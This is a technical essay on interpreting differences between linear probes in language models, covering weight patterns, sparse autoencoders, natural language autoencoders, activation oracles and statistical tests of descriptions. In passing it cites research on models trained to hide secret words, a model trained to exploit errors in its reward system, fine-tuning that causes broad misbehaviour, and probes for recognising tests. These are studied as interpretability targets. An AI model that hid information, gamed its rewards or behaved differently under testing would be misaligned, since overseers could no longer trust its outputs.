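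### Which vector to describe

At least three vectors could reasonably count as "the difference between the probes":

| Vector | How to compute it | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Difference direction, *d* | Subtract B's scaled weights from A's | How to calculate *a* − *b* from an activation |
| Difference pattern, *Σd* | Multiply *d* by the covariance matrix of the activations | How activations tend to change as *a* − *b* rises |
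| Mean difference, *m* | Subtract the average activations of the two halves | How activations differ between the halves |

Each of the difference pattern's 4,096 entries is the covariance, over all 10,000 claims, between one number in the activation and the score *a* − *b*. A large positive entry means that the corresponding activation number tends to be high when A scores a claim higher than B does.

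If the activations are Gaussian and both scores are standardised, the difference pattern and the mean difference point the same way. To see why, let *e* be the sum of the two scaled probe directions, so that *a* + *b* = *e* · (*h* − *μ*). The covariance of *a* − *b* and *a* + *b* is Var(*a*) − Var(*b*), which is zero because both variances are 1. For Gaussian activations, the average activation at given values of the two scores is then

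$$E[h-\mu \mid a-b,\ a+b] = \frac{\Sigma d}{\mathrm{Var}(a-b)}\,(a-b) + \frac{\Sigma e}{\mathrm{Var}(a+b)}\,(a+b)$$

In the half where A's answer is "true" and B's is "false", *a* − *b* is larger than |*a* + *b*|. Positive and negative values of *a* + *b* are equally likely there, so they average to zero and the last term disappears. If *c* is the average of *a* − *b* in this half, its average in the other half is −*c*. Subtracting the two average activations gives

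$$m = \frac{2c}{\mathrm{Var}(a-b)}\,\Sigma d = \frac{c}{1-\rho}\,\Sigma d$$

In the running example, *c* is about 0.25. The result depends on standardising the scores, because rescaling one probe's scores changes the difference pattern but not the mean difference.

Real activations are not Gaussian, but the difference pattern and the mean difference can still be close. For example, the model of negation with a general truth direction and a polarity direction puts activations in four clusters. If half the statements are negated, the two directions are at right angles, and their strengths match the measurements at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, then the cosine between the difference pattern and the mean difference is 0.995, ignoring noise. On real data we can compute both vectors and compare them. The mean difference needs no assumption about the shape of the data, but it uses only the 640 disputed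 claims. In the Gaussian case, its entries are about three times as noisy, relative to their size, as those of the difference pattern.

All three vectors compare the two halves with each other, since the difference direction doesn't separate disputed claims from agreed ones. To describe how disputed claims differ from agreed ones, we could subtract the average activation of the agreement set from that of the disagreement set. For Gaussian activations the result would be zero, because both sets would be symmetric around *μ*. In the negation case it would not be zero, because nearly all the disputed claims contain "not" and many of the agreed ones don't.

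### Why raw weights can mislead

Some of a probe's weights pick up a signal, and others cancel interference. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) illustrated this with brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Someone reading the weights might conclude that both channels contain the brain signal, when only the first does.

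A channel whose average doesn't differ between the classes can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes have average values of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the second channel has the same average in both. But the noise in the two channels is correlated, and the best classifier uses this correlation by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first. Its scores correlate with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix gives a pattern proportional to (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first channel differs between the classes.

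This conversion has been standard advice in brain research since then. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*, for example, uses it to find which areas of the cortex contributed to decoding speech. The full formula also divides by the covariance of the scores, but with only one score this is a single number, so dividing by it doesn't change the direction.

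The same problem arises in language models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes on activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning. The probes predicted whether copying an activation into a prompt that asks for an immediate answer would make that answer correct. To steer the model towards correct answers, the researchers built directions from the average activations of the successful and unsuccessful cases rather than from the probes' weights. They did this because the weights also cancel noise and generally don't point along the difference between the classes, which they confirmed for their own probes.

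*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) analyses how this happens in probes fitted by ordinary least squares without a penalty on large weights. The analysis treats each principal direction separately. These directions are the uncorrelated axes along which activations vary. The probe's weight on each axis is the axis's covariance with the label divided by the axis's variance. If two axes have the same covariance with the label but one has a thousandth of the variance, that one gets a thousand times the weight. Multiplying the weights by the activations' covariance matrix undoes this division.

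The weights are still the right choice for computing scores, because only *d* determines exactly how much higher A scores a claim than B does. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the weights can also separate classes better than the averages can, because logistic regression uses every training activation. So it makes sense to choose texts with *d* and to use the pattern or the mean difference with tools that expect something like an activation.

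### Reading the texts at both ends

The simplest way to describe a direction is to score many texts on it, put the highest and lowest in separate lists, and ask a person or a language model what distinguishes the two lists. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, trace the automated version to work from 2023 on individual neurons in GPT-2. In that work, a language model proposed a label for a neuron, and the researchers tested how well the label predicted the neuron's activity on other text. The researchers acknowledged that this test can't distinguish a label that captures what the neuron responds to from one that is merely correlated with it and may fail when the data change.

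For our two probes, the top of the list could contain confident statements such as "this compound does not bind to the receptor", and the bottom could contain "this compound slows tumour growth". The probes agree about most claims at the extremes, so a property common there may not be common among the 640 disputed claims. Making a second pair of lists from the disputed claims alone would be sensible.

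The logit lens is a shortcut that needs no texts. It multiplies a vector by the matrix a model uses to choose its next token, then lists the tokens with the highest and lowest results. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tried this on the weights of probes that predict which reasoning steps are important. The tokens had no clear meaning in any of the models, datasets or layers. At one layer, the top tokens included "Haarlem", "Cartoon" and "perfectly". The study used the raw weights, so it doesn't show whether the patterns would have given better results.

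### Splitting the vector into named features

A sparse autoencoder gives each feature a vector *f*<sub>i</sub> in activation space and rewrites an activation as a sum of a few of these vectors, each multiplied by the strength *z*<sub>i</sub> of its feature. Since *a* − *b* is linear in the activation, we can split it up in the same way:

$$a-b = \text{constant} + \sum_i z_i\,(d\cdot f_i) + d\cdot r$$

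where *r* is the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The product *d* · *f*<sub>i</sub> is how much *a* − *b* rises when feature *i* gets stronger by one unit.

Suppose a feature named "contains 'does not' before a verb" is active in 61% of one half and 4% of the other, always with strength 1, and its *d* · *f* is 0.3. It contributes (0.61 − 0.04) × 0.3 ≈ 0.17 to the gap in average *a* − *b* between the halves. The whole gap is 0.50, so this feature accounts for about a third of it. A feature named "mentions a medicine" contributes nothing to the gap if it is equally common and strong in both halves, even if its *d* · *f* is large.

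Computing the features of real claims and then subtracting is safer than running the autoencoder directly on the difference pattern. In most designs, a feature's strength can't be negative, so the autoencoder can't assign negative strengths to features that are more common in the second half. The difference pattern also lacks the large component that all of the model's activations share, which was present in the activations the autoencoder was trained on.

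The leftover term *d* · *r* shows how much the features miss. It could be large for two similar probes, because *a* − *b* varies so little in our example that even a small error in reproducing an activation might matter. The features that people can name may also explain less than they seem to. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, a small model, as it completed sentences with one of two names. The full dictionary explained 99.7% of the variation in the activations, but the fifteen features that clearly responded to particular names explained only 31%. When Munigety switched off all fifteen, the model still chose the right name in 98% of prompts. The most selective features also tended to have the least effect on its output. With a linear probe, we can at least calculate each feature's effect on the score instead of inferring it from how well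 the feature's name fits.

### Natural language autoencoders

An activation verbalizer turns a vector directly into a description, without a fixed dictionary. The most developed kind is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study.

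One copy is the verbalizer. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. The researchers replace the numbers that normally represent this token with the activation, suitably scaled, and the verbalizer writes a few short snippets of text. The other copy is the reconstructor, which reads the snippets and outputs a vector. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take an activation *h* from ordinary text, scaled to length 1.
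2. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions of it.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description *z* back into a vector *R*(*z*), without seeing *h* or the original text.
4. Give each description the reward −|*h* − *R*(*z*)|², and use reinforcement learning to make descriptions with higher rewards more likely.
5. Adjust the reconstructor so that its vectors come closer to the originals.

When both vectors have length 1, the reward equals −2(1 − cos *θ*), where *θ* is the angle between them. A perfect reconstruction gets 0, and one at right angles to the original gets −2. The reward requires no human labels. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* treats an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

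This reward does not require readable English, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, had written of the text before each activation. They also penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from this style. With the summaries alone, the reconstructor explained 30% to 40% of the variation in activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the figure only slightly, so there is little sign that their wording contains a hidden code.

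The descriptions can help researchers find the cause of a model's behavior. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions of its activations referred to Russian well before the answer began, and in one case before the prompt had mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

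They also edited descriptions to test whether this changed the model's behaviour. At the end of a line of verse, the verbalizer's text suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activation. The model then ended the next line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

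To apply an NLA to our probes, we could give the verbalizer the difference pattern *Σd* and then its opposite, −*Σd*. These invented outputs show what we would hope for:

*Σd* corresponds to pharmacology statements that report a negative finding, such as "does not bind" or "has no effect on", and −*Σd* corresponds to statements of a positive result, such as "slows growth" or "improves resistance".

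The verbalizer receives every vector at the same length, so its output can't reflect how large the difference between A and B is. Even if they differed only because of chance in training, it would probably still write a fluent description.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?". Researchers train it on questions whose answers they know, usually because the answers follow from the text that produced the activation. With an oracle, we can ask about a particular property even if a summary wouldn't mention it. For two probes, we could ask whether the difference pattern is related to negation.

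The drawback is that a question can suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles from their verbalizers and found that simple changes to a question's wording shifted scores by about 10%. When asked about a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a fabricated explanation about a memorable brand name. If we ask an oracle about negation and it answers "yes", the idea may have come from our question. If an NLA mentions negation without being asked about it, that is better evidence, because the NLA gets the same prompt for every vector.

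### Verbalizing differences between activations

An NLA learns to describe whole activations, so it may not be able to describe the difference between two. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether it can, using NLAs for four models: Qwen2.5-7B, two sizes of Gemma 3, and Llama-3.3-70B.

The first test used word analogies, such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". The activations for the first three words were combined as king + woman − man, and the verbalizer's text was checked for the word "queen". The test included 30,176 such combinations, covering capitals, currencies, verb forms and other relations. At the position of the word itself, between 80% and 87% of outputs named the target, depending on the model. The two added words often appeared too, but the subtracted word almost never did.

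Two checks make it unlikely that the verbalizer reached "queen" just by starting from "woman" and moving to a related word. Outputs that contained neither of the added words named the target even more often, in 91% to 95% of cases. Where the third word's activation never led to the target by itself, the combination still did so in 77% to 82% of outputs.

This is encouraging for probes because it suggests that the verbalizer handles minus signs correctly, which it must do to distinguish *Σd* from −*Σd*. But king + woman − man adds two activations and subtracts one, so it contains the component common to all activations once. That component cancels out in a plain difference between two activations and is also absent from the difference pattern.

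Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested plain differences on fine-tuned copies of ordinary models. Each copy was trained to give hints about a hidden word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. There were twenty words for each of the four models. The researchers gave the copy and the original the same neutral prompt, subtracted one activation from the other, and verbalized the result. With four attempts per difference, they recovered most of the hidden words from at least one token position. The best positions came before the user's message, where the activation doesn't depend on what the user asks. A few words, especially "book" and "song", also turned up for models with other hidden words, so the researchers recommend comparing each output with those from other fine-tuned models.

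They then trained two of the NLAs further on differences, adding a bonus for naming the right word to the usual reconstruction reward. They trained on six of the secret-keeping models and the word analogies, and tested on seven models with new words. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of outputs that named the model's own hidden word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of the other models' words mostly stayed below 2%. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%, mainly on words the NLA had already named occasionally.

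The extra training made the Qwen verbalizer name the hidden word more often but mention hints and secrecy less. If someone trained a verbalizer on pairs of probes with known differences, a bonus for single words could similarly make it less likely to mention properties such as "denies that an effect exists".

The last test most closely resembles an investigation in which nobody knows what to look for. Three versions of Qwen2.5-7B had been trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports. Such training tends to make models misbehave beyond the topic they were trained on. An agent tried to work out what the training had done from each method's output, and received a grade from 1 to 5. The table gives the average grade over five runs.

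| Training data | Activation difference lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Agent with no access to activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The agent without access to activations could send up to five prompts to both models, while the other agents sent none. The activation difference lens performed best and needs no training. It applies the logit lens to the difference, inserts the difference into prompts, and adds it to the model's activations to see how the output changes.

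Blasi Núñez and colleagues looked into why the NLA came third. Its outputs usually opened with a label for genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned financial advice only in passing. Because these labels appeared in nearly every output, the agent treated them as the main finding. The outputs often did contain the information, and a reader who knew to ignore the labels might have done better.

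The vectors in these experiments were all differences or other combinations of activations, not differences between probe weights. In the model comparisons, both activations came from the same text. The mean difference between our two halves is the closest match, since it is a difference between averages of activations. The difference pattern is nearly as close if the Gaussian argument holds. These results provide hardly any support for the raw difference direction.

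### False claims

Verbalizer outputs often contain made-up details. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on a text about Korean historical records, the output falsely described the text as referring to a specific chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Across many texts, claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the subject. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

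The researchers recommend reading for themes and trusting claims more when they recur at neighbouring tokens. In their data, recurring claims were more likely to be true. They also deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to check any particular claim.

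Invented details are harder to catch when the description is of a probe difference. If a description of an ordinary activation mentions a chronicle, we can check the text and see that it doesn't contain one. A difference pattern comes from 10,000 claims, so there is no single text to check. It also has no neighbouring tokens to compare, but we could get a similar check by computing the pattern separately on several random parts of the data and keeping only the themes that come up each time.

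Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce false claims with an extra reward. A language model compared each description with the original text, raising the reward for true claims and lowering it for false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims but became vague. For example, one description said "Academic event or presentation announcement" instead of naming a Korean language club at a university. Applying the reward only during a short final phase made claims substantially more accurate with only a slight increase in vagueness. However, it also made the verbalizer somewhat less likely to name a concept that the researchers had added to the activations, which is a drawback for verbalizing a direction.

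### Identifying without explaining

Šekrst and Geld object to the training goal because a description can contain enough information to pick out an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a description with two parts: the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the first part alone. If so, deleting the second part or replacing it with a false one would hardly change the reward, as long as the new wording led to a similar vector.

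The editing experiments seem to answer this. In one, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the verbalizer's text and steered the model with the resulting vector. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector.

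Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the state to the model's choice, but argue that it doesn't show whether the state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs, because all three would respond the same way. They add that the evidence came from intervening on the model, while the reconstruction score would have been just as high for a wrong description of the same state.

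I find their distinction convincing, but it matters less for our purpose than for theirs. To judge two probes, people mainly need a property that identifies the disputed claims, and "denies that an effect exists" can do this without explaining the model's reasoning. The objection would apply to a description such as "B scores denials lower because they are rarer in its training data", since the reconstruction reward would not make that explanation more likely to be true.

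### Do verbalizers add anything to the text?

An activation contains a lot of information about the text that produced it, so a verbalizer could infer the text and generate comments on that. We would then learn nothing that we couldn't learn by reading the text ourselves.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide good evidence against the strongest version of this worry. They took models that were hiding the words "moon", "ship" and "snow" and gave them identical prompts containing none of these words. The NLAs, which they had not retrained for these models, named the word the model was hiding at 12% to 25% of token positions in the shared text, and a word another model was hiding at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

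Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model has but can't easily report. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, old books and essays by language learners, and asked it, in 32 wordings, for the author's age group, the historical period or the writer's native language. With nearly every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read verbalizations of its own activations than when it read the documents. But a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, was much more accurate than Qwen from the documents alone, which leaves less for verbalizations to add.

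For our claims, then, a current model reading the 640 disputed texts might notice everything an NLA would. Verbalizers seem more promising when the texts don't contain the answer, as with probes that follow the model's judgment of its own work, but they may fail there too. Bazzani and Mossing had an NLA read activations from multiple-choice questions that Qwen had got wrong, to find out whether a misleading hint had caused the mistake. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

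### Newer versions and the choice of layer

More training doesn't always produce more useful descriptions. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every test score rose during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Scores for finding hidden words mostly kept rising until round 500, but those for historical periods and for the methods behind maths answers fell, even though reconstruction was still improving. A likely reason is that training rewards whatever most helps rebuild the vector, which may not be what an investigator wants to know.

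Their improved NLA also reads several layers at once and a summary of the earlier tokens, and it did better than the original recipe on most tests. Reading several layers matters because a standard NLA is trained on only one, typically about two thirds of the way through the model. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated a model trained to exploit errors in its reward system, the text from an NLA near the middle layer referred to those errors. The text from an NLA at a later layer did not, but it did refer to particular habits that resulted from them.

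One of Bazzani and Mossing's tests comes close to verbalizing a direction. They computed vectors for 58 concepts from contrasting passages, added each vector to the activations of unrelated documents at layer 12, ran the rest of the model, and checked whether the verbalizer named the concept when reading a later layer. We could do the same with the difference pattern, adding it to the activations of ordinary claims and looking for themes that the verbalizer mentions only after the addition. The verbalizer would then receive something much more like a real activation. This method could also describe directions from layers the NLA never trained on, as long as their effects are still present at the layer it reads.

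Some faults may leave no trace at the layer an NLA reads. The negation fault in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, is gone by the middle layers, so an NLA two thirds of the way up might not be able to describe it. Training a new one for an early layer is possible but takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors. Reading the highest- and lowest-scoring texts works at any layer and takes almost no compute, so it is probably the best place to start.

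## How can a description be tested?

A language model can produce a fluent description even when there is nothing to describe, so a description should at least predict disagreements on claims that weren't used to find it. Changing the described property and finding that the gap between the two probes' scores also changes is stronger evidence. Control comparisons show what the same procedure produces for probes that don't differ in any interesting way, and planting a known difference tests whether the procedure can find it.

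Untested descriptions are often wrong. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models look for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as which dishes get longer recipes in French than in English. They then tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 new queries. Existing methods rely on a model's judgement without a statistical test, and an estimated 40% to 95% of the patterns they reported were false. Text from natural language autoencoders needs testing too. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that this text usually identifies the right activation but barely helps to distinguish a true account of that activation from a false one.

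### Predicting disagreements on new claims

Suppose the laboratory compares a new pair of probes, again called A and B, on a new batch of 10,000 claims. They disagree about 640. A proposer that read a separate batch has suggested the description "denies that an effect exists", which fits 62% of the disagreements and 9% of the agreements:

| | Probes disagree | Probes agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
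| **Denial** | 397 | 842 | 1,239 |
| **Not a denial** | 243 | 8,518 | 8,761 |
| **Total** | 640 | 9,360 | 10,000 |

The pairwise score (the classification accuracy used earlier for pairs of texts) is 0.5 + (0.62 − 0.09)/2 = 0.765. So denials are more common among the disagreements, but we can't tell from the score alone how much of the disagreement they account for.

Coverage, the share of disagreements that fit the description, is 62%. The other 243 need a different explanation, even if this description is correct.

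Precision is the share of claims matching the description on which the probes disagree. Here it is 397 out of 1,239, or 32%. A fair summary is that the probes disagree about 32% of denials and 2.8% of other claims.

Precision depends on how rare disagreements are. If the probes disagreed about only 64 claims, and denials still made up 62% of disagreements and 9% of agreements, the pairwise score and coverage would not change, but precision would fall to about 4%. Precision is easy to overestimate when a verifier reads equal numbers of disagreements and agreements to save money, because 87% of the denials in such a sample would be disagreements.

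A description can have low precision and still identify the cause of the disagreements. Suppose B scores every denial 0.92 standard deviations lower than A does, and the probes otherwise give identical scores. They then disagree only about denials that A scores between 0 and 0.92, which B scores below the threshold of 0. If A's scores for denials follow a standard bell curve, that is only 32% of denials, even though B scores all of them lower. We can check for this by comparing the average *a* − *b* for all denials with the average for all other claims, instead of counting only disagreements.

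### Testing within and across contexts

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, by Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, uses a careful version of this test to compare an original model with a modified one. The researchers group related prompts into contexts and split each context in two, keeping all responses to one prompt on the same side. We would similarly keep all claims about one compound on the same side, since near-copies on both sides would make the test too easy.

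A language model reads 20 pairs of responses from one side and describes how the two models that wrote them differ. A second language model then reads the description and one response from the other side, without being told which model wrote it, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the first of the two models. The AUC (also called AUROC) of these ratings measures how well the description distinguishes the two models' responses. For a yes-or-no property, the AUC equals the pairwise score. It is calculated both on responses from the context the description came from and on responses from other contexts.

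The table gives results for three kinds of modification. Each has 135 descriptions, one per group of statements about values and personality. The AUCs are averages over the descriptions that passed a significance test.

| Modification | Descriptions that passed | AUC within context | AUC in other contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
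| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | – | – |

A large drop between contexts would suggest that a description holds only locally. But part of the drop here probably occurs because the within-context ratings also determined which descriptions passed, so their averages favour descriptions that were lucky on those particular responses.

The result for unlearning depends on the prompts. When Pope and colleagues used the openings of Wikipedia sentences instead, about 10 of 50 descriptions passed, with an average AUC of 0.59. Those descriptions were of a model that often left answers incomplete or got facts wrong.

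The number of judgements also limits what can pass. For *N* graded ratings, split equally between the two models, the smallest AUC that counts as significant is roughly

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\min} \approx 0.5 + \frac{z}{\sqrt{3N}}$$

where *z* depends on how strict the test is. With a strict correction for 135 descriptions, *z* is about 3.4, so the minimum is 0.72 with 80 ratings and 0.60 with 400. Halving the smallest detectable gap above 0.5 takes four times as many ratings.

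### Testing many descriptions at once

If we test 60 useless descriptions at the usual 5% level, about three will pass by luck. Pope and colleagues corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It uses each description's p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if the description were useless. We sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest *i* for which the *i*-th p-value is at most 0.05 × *i*/60, and accept the first *i* descriptions. A description needs a p-value below about 0.0008 to pass on its own, but ten can pass together if all ten p-values are below 0.0083. On average, at most 5% of the accepted descriptions are then useless.

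That guarantee can fail when tests depend on each other in complicated ways, and descriptions of the same claims often overlap. Madras and colleagues used e-values, which work under any kind of dependence. An e-value is like the money we would have after starting with $1 and betting, at fair odds, that a description is right. They convert a p-value *p* into an e-value with

$$E = \kappa\, p^{\kappa-1}$$

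for some *κ* between 0 and 1 that they choose beforehand. With *κ* = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5. If a second batch of new claims gives the same result, we can multiply the two and get 25, so it is possible to keep testing a promising description in stages. To accept *k* of 60 descriptions with a 5% false discovery rate, each needs an e-value of at least 1,200/*k*.

This is a demanding standard. Madras and colleagues gave half of the queries to existing search methods and kept the other half for testing. The false discovery rate fell to around the 10% target, but the methods also made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. Part of this loss came from having to fix the maximum number of descriptions in advance. A new method that adjusts to the number actually tested made more true discoveries at the same target.

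### Changing the property on purpose

Held-out prediction can't distinguish a cause from something that tends to accompany it. For example, suppose the probes disagree because a text reports a negative result, and such texts mention placebos more often. Then "mentions a placebo" would also predict disagreements. To find out whether a property matters, we can write new texts with and without it.

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) includes one prompt for writing a sentence that fits a description of an internal feature and another for writing a neutral sentence on an unrelated topic. Comparing the two sentences is useful for checking whether the description works for new text, but they differ in much more than the described property. A minimal pair, such as "this compound binds to the receptor" and "this compound does not bind to the receptor", changes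 as little else as possible.

Unfortunately, adding "not" also changes whether the claim is true, so both probes' scores ought to move. We can handle this with groups of four claims whose truth people know. Suppose a probe that works properly gives true claims a score of 1 and false ones a score of −1. The table shows *a* − *b* for two possible faults:

| Claim | B scores every denial 0.9 too low | A's scores are reversed on denials |
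|---|---|---|
| Aspirin lowers fever (true) | 0 | 0 |
| Chalk lowers fever (false) | 0 | 0 |
| Aspirin does not lower fever (false) | 0.9 | 2 |
| Chalk does not lower fever (true) | 0.9 | −2 |

With the first fault, denial raises *a* − *b* by 0.9 whether or not the claim is true. With the second, the effects on true and false denials cancel, so the average change is zero and we would miss the fault unless we looked at the two groups separately. We should also use scores instead of yes-or-no answers, because both probes still classify all four claims correctly with the first fault.

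These claims are easy, though, and a probe may behave differently on hard ones. For claims nobody can check, we can change the wording without changing the meaning, for example from "does not bind" to "fails to bind". If this changes *a* − *b*, the probes are responding differently to something other than truth. Such a change would also suggest a narrower description, such as "contains the word 'not'".

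Some properties are easier to isolate. In the secret-bit game, Jayabahu used pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, "ally" or "rival". The system prompt fixes the bit, so changing that word doesn't change the truth, and a probe that tracks only the truth should give the same output for both prompts.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used edits like these on a large scale to test explanations of language models' behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a short function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30. Some other edits that the investigating model had flagged as promising changed the rate of a behaviour by 15 percentage points or less, so a plausible explanation can easily fail this test. The researchers also filtered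 out edits that changed several things at once.

The test takes less compute for probes than for behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses for each prompt because a language model's responses vary, but a probe always gives the same text the same score, so each version needs only one run.

### Comparisons with nothing to find

As a control, we run the whole procedure again on a comparison that should produce no interesting description, for example after shuffling the "disagree" and "agree" labels among the claims. If we test 60 unrelated properties that each fit 12% of the 10,000 claims, the best pairwise score will be about 0.52 by chance, far below 0.765. With only 32 claims in each set and properties that fit half of them, the best of 60 will score about 0.65. A description of a small cluster therefore needs to score much higher than 0.65 or pass a test on new claims.

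Shuffling checks for coincidences, but not whether the disagreement is related to how A and B differ in training. To check that, we can compare two versions of A. If "denies that an effect exists" also describes where they disagree, the description is probably not specific to B. With logistic regression, changing the random seed produces a different version only if it changes the training statements, because the method reaches the same solution from any starting point, whereas CCS can reach different solutions from the same data.

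The versions must differ in more than their sample of statements. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studied directions meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Two directions from the same prompt wording but different halves of the data had a cosine of 0.9995. When the wording differed too, the cosine was only 0.37. A control that changes only the data would therefore be too lenient, because two such versions would hardly disagree.

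Jayabahu found something similar with truth probes. Probes fitted separately for each of 14 wordings of the system prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival conversations. A single probe, fitted with a different wording, had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000 on the same 14 cases.

Random directions provide another control. We want one that disagrees with A about as often as B does, so we can mix a little randomness into A's scores:

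$$b^* = \rho\, a + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; r$$

Here *r* is the score from a random direction, standardised and adjusted to be uncorrelated with *a*. If *ρ* matches the correlation between A and B, this artificial probe should disagree with A about as often as B does. A description that keeps appearing with different random directions may just describe claims near A's threshold, or a property that accounts for much of the variation in activations.

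How well random directions score depends partly on the measure. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), random directions stayed close to an AUROC of 0.5 at every layer of six models. Noël's measure takes the best layer and counts separation in either direction, which makes high scores by chance much more likely. On that measure, directions built with randomly flipped labels reached between 70% and 116% of previously published scores. A control should go through every selection step used in the real comparison, including the choice of layer and of the best description.

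### Planting a known difference

A description could pass these tests and still miss the main difference between the probes. To find out how often a method produces such descriptions, we need cases where we know the main difference because someone deliberately created it.

Mallen and Belrose (2023) created models for this kind of test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, an early version of the study by Mallen, Brumley and colleagues. They fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models that answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make a systematic error when it contains Bob. In Bob's version of addition, for example, a sum counts as correct if its first digit is one too high.

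One dataset suits our problem especially well. The task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and Bob's answers depend on whether the second sentence contains a negation word. We could fit one probe to the correct answers on Bob's prompts and another to Bob's answers. If both probes worked perfectly, the second sentence would always contain a negation word in one half of the disagreement set and never in the other. A good method should produce a description of this pattern without hints.

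But a planted difference in a model's answers doesn't guarantee a clean difference between probes. When Mallen and Belrose trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, the AUROC averaged over all methods ranged from 0.88 on science questions to 0.52 on the hardest dataset. If a probe is barely better than chance, most of its disagreements with another probe will be noise, and a description method should ideally return no description.

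Pope and colleagues planted 36 personas in a model by adding instructions, such as telling it to answer like someone interested in art. For each persona, they looked for differences using prompts about the 35 other topics. Nearly all the resulting descriptions passed the held-out test, but only about 65% named the planted persona. The rest mostly described related but less specific traits, yet their average AUC was still 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that named the persona. So a description can score very high on held-out data without identifying the right property.

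Planting differences of several sizes, including zero, is also useful. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) does this by rebuilding real answers from language models so that no special effects remain, then shifting the answers of chosen groups by a known amount. When the shift is zero, every effect a method reports is a false positive.

For probes, we could take two versions of A whose scores have a correlation of 0.98 and lower one version's scores by 0.4 standard deviations on every claim that mentions an animal. Under the Gaussian model, the two versions would then disagree on about 16% of those claims, up from 6.4%. We could find the weakest pattern the method can detect by making the shift smaller until it no longer reports animals.

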